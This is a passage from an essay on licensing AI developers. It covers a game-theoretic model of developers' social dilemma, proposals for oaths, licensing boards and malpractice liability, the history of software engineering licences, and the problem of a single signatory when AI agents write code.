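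Trust law requires a trustee with several beneficiaries to treat them impartially. Kolt thinks AI agents should likewise serve interests beyond their user's, but leaves open whose interests and how to weigh them. Impartiality also doesn't settle the loan decision, because a trustee could defend either threshold as fair to everyone.

### Why a developer who objects may still build the system

A licensed profession could owe duties to people who are not customers. In *The social dilemma in AI development*, Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai (2021) start from a question developers have asked them at conferences, whether to risk losing their jobs over ethical concerns. Suppose the developers of a hiring tool discover that it discriminates against minorities, and that correcting this would make it perform worse. They tell their managers, who are indifferent and hint that the developers could be replaced.

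Strümke and colleagues call this a social dilemma. Society would do best if every developer refused to build such tools, but refusing costs each developer so much that they don't. Some invented numbers show how the dilemma works. The table gives the value of each outcome to one developer, who cares most about having a job but also about living in a fair society:

| | Other developers would refuse | Other developers would build it |
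|---|---|---|
| This developer refuses | 8 (keeps the job, and the company fixes the tool) | 0 (loses the job, and a replacement builds the tool) |
| This developer builds it | 10 (wins a promotion for saving the project) | 6 (keeps the job but regrets the tool) |

Each developer does better by building the tool, whether the others refuse (10 rather than 8) or build it too (6 rather than 0). If all the developers reason this way, each gets 6 instead of the 8 they would have got by all refusing. A promise to refuse doesn't solve the problem, because each developer would gain by breaking it.

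Now suppose that building such a tool can cost a developer their licence, and that this loss is worth 40, because it ends a career rather than one job. The expected cost of building is 40 multiplied by the chance of punishment:

| Chance of losing the licence | Value of building if others refuse (refusing gives 8) | Value of building if others build (refusing gives 0) | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
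| 1% | 9.6 | 5.6 | Build |
| 10% | 6 | 2 | Do what the others do |
| 20% | 2 | −2 | Refuse |

With these numbers, refusing becomes the best choice in every case once the chance of punishment exceeds 15%. At 10%, developers will refuse if they trust their colleagues to refuse too, which is how Davis thought a professional code works. Otherwise, they will still build the tool. At 1%, the licence makes no practical difference.

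Medical boards rarely punish doctors, so a board for AI developers might well leave them at the bottom of this range. Real developers may fear ruin more than the calculation implies, and many would refuse out of conscience. Even so, the calculation shows why a licence needs a board that actively enforces it.

Strümke and colleagues expect the solution for developers to help companies too. Companies face their own dilemma, because one that slows down for ethical reasons may lose business to a rival. If no company could find developers willing to do unethical work, none would gain an advantage from it. They also say that doctors can refuse such work without fear of repercussions, though they concede that the system isn't foolproof. That claim is too strong, because Brovont lost his job despite his licence and his profession's code. A licence makes it harder for an employer to find a willing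 replacement, but it doesn't stop the employer from dismissing someone who objects.

### Proposals for oaths and licences

The mildest proposal is an oath. In 2018 Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, published a version of the Hippocratic Oath for people who work on AI. An oath is easy to adopt and can remind people of what they already believe. Experiments suggest that some wordings reduce dishonesty for a short time and others have no effect, so an oath would do little to help developers resist a manager's pressure to meet a deadline.

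Mittelstadt found it odd that societies license doctors and lawyers but not the people who build systems to assist or replace them. He suggested first licensing developers of high-risk systems and of systems for public bodies, such as face recognition for the police. Strümke and colleagues would go further and license everyone who develops medium- or high-risk AI. National organisations would keep registers of developers and write the professional code. Parliaments would make the licence compulsory but leave the code's content to the profession, because legislation is too slow to keep up with the technology.

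Sharma proposes the most complete scheme. Universities would offer accredited degrees with compulsory courses in safety and ethics. Graduates would need a licence to build commercial AI products, and it would be federal because a system built in one state is soon used in all of them. A board of practitioners and lay members would set standards and could fine, suspend or expel those who broke them. Courts would then apply the malpractice standard to individual engineers.

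Sharma argues that the need for basic competence would alone justify much of this. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, developers produced hundreds of tools to diagnose patients or predict how they would fare, some within four weeks. One review of 62 models that read chest scans found none fit for clinical use, often because of elementary mistakes in training and testing. An exam could cover such mistakes even though nobody has settled standards for the most advanced models. It would help most with small suppliers, because leading companies already employ people who know how to avoid these mistakes.

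Sharma's licensed engineers would also have duties to third parties. Courts once let only a professional's own client sue for financial loss, but they have gradually relaxed this rule. In 2014, for example, California's Supreme Court held that the main architects of a San Francisco apartment complex owed a duty of care to the future owners, even though the architects had a contract only with the property developer. The owners had complained that their homes overheated. Loan applicants are in much the same position, since they also depend on experts hired by someone else. Other courts are stricter. New York lets third parties sue accountants only if their relationship came close to a contract, and most loan applicants would fail that test.

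A licensing board could investigate complaints from people who suspect that a model treated them unfairly but would struggle to show the concrete injury that a federal court requires. The threat of discipline might also make engineers test their models more carefully.

Sharma also argues that malpractice law would protect careful engineers from unsympathetic jurors, as Choi expects too. It would also let engineers refuse orders that conflict with professional standards. A hospital cannot make a doctor see twice as many patients a day if that would mean negligent care. Similarly, if the profession decided that publishing the most capable models was against the public interest, Meta could not order its engineers to publish one. Sharma expects employers to pay for malpractice insurance, which would give managers a reason not to push engineers into bad decisions.

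Insurance would also weaken the threat of a lawsuit, because engineers have less to fear when their employer pays the damages. Insurance cannot replace a revoked licence, so engineers' protection against their employers depends more on the licensing board than on the courts. The board could protect them only on matters where the profession has taken a position. It could back an engineer who refused to skip a required test, but not one who objected to a product that the standards allowed.

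### What became of the software engineering licence

In 1998, Texas became the first American state to license software engineers. The ACM, which was then working with the IEEE Computer Society to define what a software engineer should know, concluded in 1999 that licensing was premature and would not make software more reliable. It left the joint project in 2000. Its experts worried that a licence would give the public false confidence, since nobody knew how to guarantee that a complex program was safe. They also complained that candidates would have to pass a general engineering exam in subjects that programmers seldom use.

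Most programmers also did not need the licence. Texas, like many other states, lets companies employ unlicensed engineers to work on their own products. Because of this exemption, most American engineers have no licence, including many who design cars and aircraft. Licensing mainly affects engineers who sign plans for buildings and bridges or sell their services to the public. The exemption helps to explain why so few people took the national software engineering exam before its organisers dropped it in 2019.

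This history is fair evidence against an optional licence, because few people will take a difficult exam that employers don't ask for. It is weaker evidence against a compulsory one, which no American state has tried for software. But it does show that a compulsory licence for AI engineers could fail if Congress kept the usual exemption for company employees, because the law would then not apply to nearly everyone at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

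The ACM's worry about false confidence is still serious, because the developers of the most advanced AI models understand their systems less well than programmers understood theirs in 1999. Sharma replies, as to Choi, that the profession can organise first and develop standards later. That is reasonable for the long term, but the first licences would certify knowledge that the profession did not yet have. A board could reduce this risk if its licences required people to follow a process, such as testing a model on every group it will affect and recording the results, and did not imply that the model was safe.

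### The risk of protecting insiders

Licensed professions also tend to use their powers against competitors. In the 2000s, dentists in North Carolina began to complain that beauty salons and mall kiosks were whitening teeth for less money. Few complaints mentioned harm to customers. The state's dental board, most of whose members were practising dentists, sent at least 47 letters ordering people to stop, and the unlicensed providers left the market. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that such a board can be liable under competition law unless the state actively supervises it.

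A board of engineers from the largest AI companies would have similar temptations. It could set standards that only a rich company can meet, or treat a rival's method as malpractice. It might also shut out people who taught themselves or trained abroad. Sharma's lay members would help if there were enough of them to outvote the engineers, and active supervision by the state would help more.

Sharma also argues that licensing people instead of companies or models would help competition. Large companies have supported government licences for AI systems, perhaps because smaller rivals would struggle to get them. An engineer with a personal licence could leave and start a competing firm. This advantage is limited, since a new firm would still have to pay for insurance and compliance, as well as computing power, which would be much more expensive than either.

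### Whom to license

Strümke and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has defined an AI developer, and warn that companies will deny employing any if the definition allows it. Engineers, data labelers, product managers and specialists in law or linguistics all contribute to a large model. Licensing all of them would be absurd, but licensing only those who write the training code would leave out the manager who sets the release date.

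Sharma suggests that an AI profession could borrow a rule from structural engineering, so that one licensed person approved each product and answered for everything from the data to the safety tests. In 1981 two suspended walkways collapsed in the lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City and killed 114 people. The builders had changed the way the walkways hung from the ceiling, and nobody checked the change properly. The engineer in charge argued that others were responsible for that detail. The American Society of Civil Engineers rejected this defence and held that an engineer whose seal is on the design answers for all of it, and Missouri took away his licence.

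If one licensed person had to sign off on each high-risk AI system, that person could not claim that somebody else made the decision. This requirement would also suit countries that import most of their AI. Doctors generally need a licence where the patient is, and a country could similarly require a licensed signatory for any high-risk system sold there, wherever the company trained it. A rule based on where training takes place would only encourage companies to move. Neither rule would cover models that people download free from abroad.

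No one person can verify a model that hundreds of people built, however, in the way a structural engineer can check the calculations for a walkway. The company would also choose the signatory, and could replace one who refused to approve a release or pressure them to change their mind, as Thiokol's managers pressured Lund until he approved the Challenger launch. To make this harder, the law could require the company to tell the regulator about any refusal and to wait for an outside review before asking anyone else to approve the release.

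AI systems now write much of the code at leading companies, which weakens any scheme that licenses human developers. In the hiring example, developers who refused together had power because the company could not replace them all. If an AI agent can build the tool overnight, the company no longer needs any of them to agree, and a joint refusal has no more power than one developer's refusal. Strümke and colleagues wrote in 2021, when this was not yet a practical concern.

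The signatory's power comes from a law that forbids release without a signature and does not depend on writing code, so approval is a better thing to license than programming. But human reviewers cannot keep up with everything that AI agents produce, and Kolt quotes legal scholars who find it paradoxical to rely on people to check systems designed to outperform them. Signatories would need their own testing tools and staff, and enough time to use them, but a company in a hurry to release its product would have reason to give them less.
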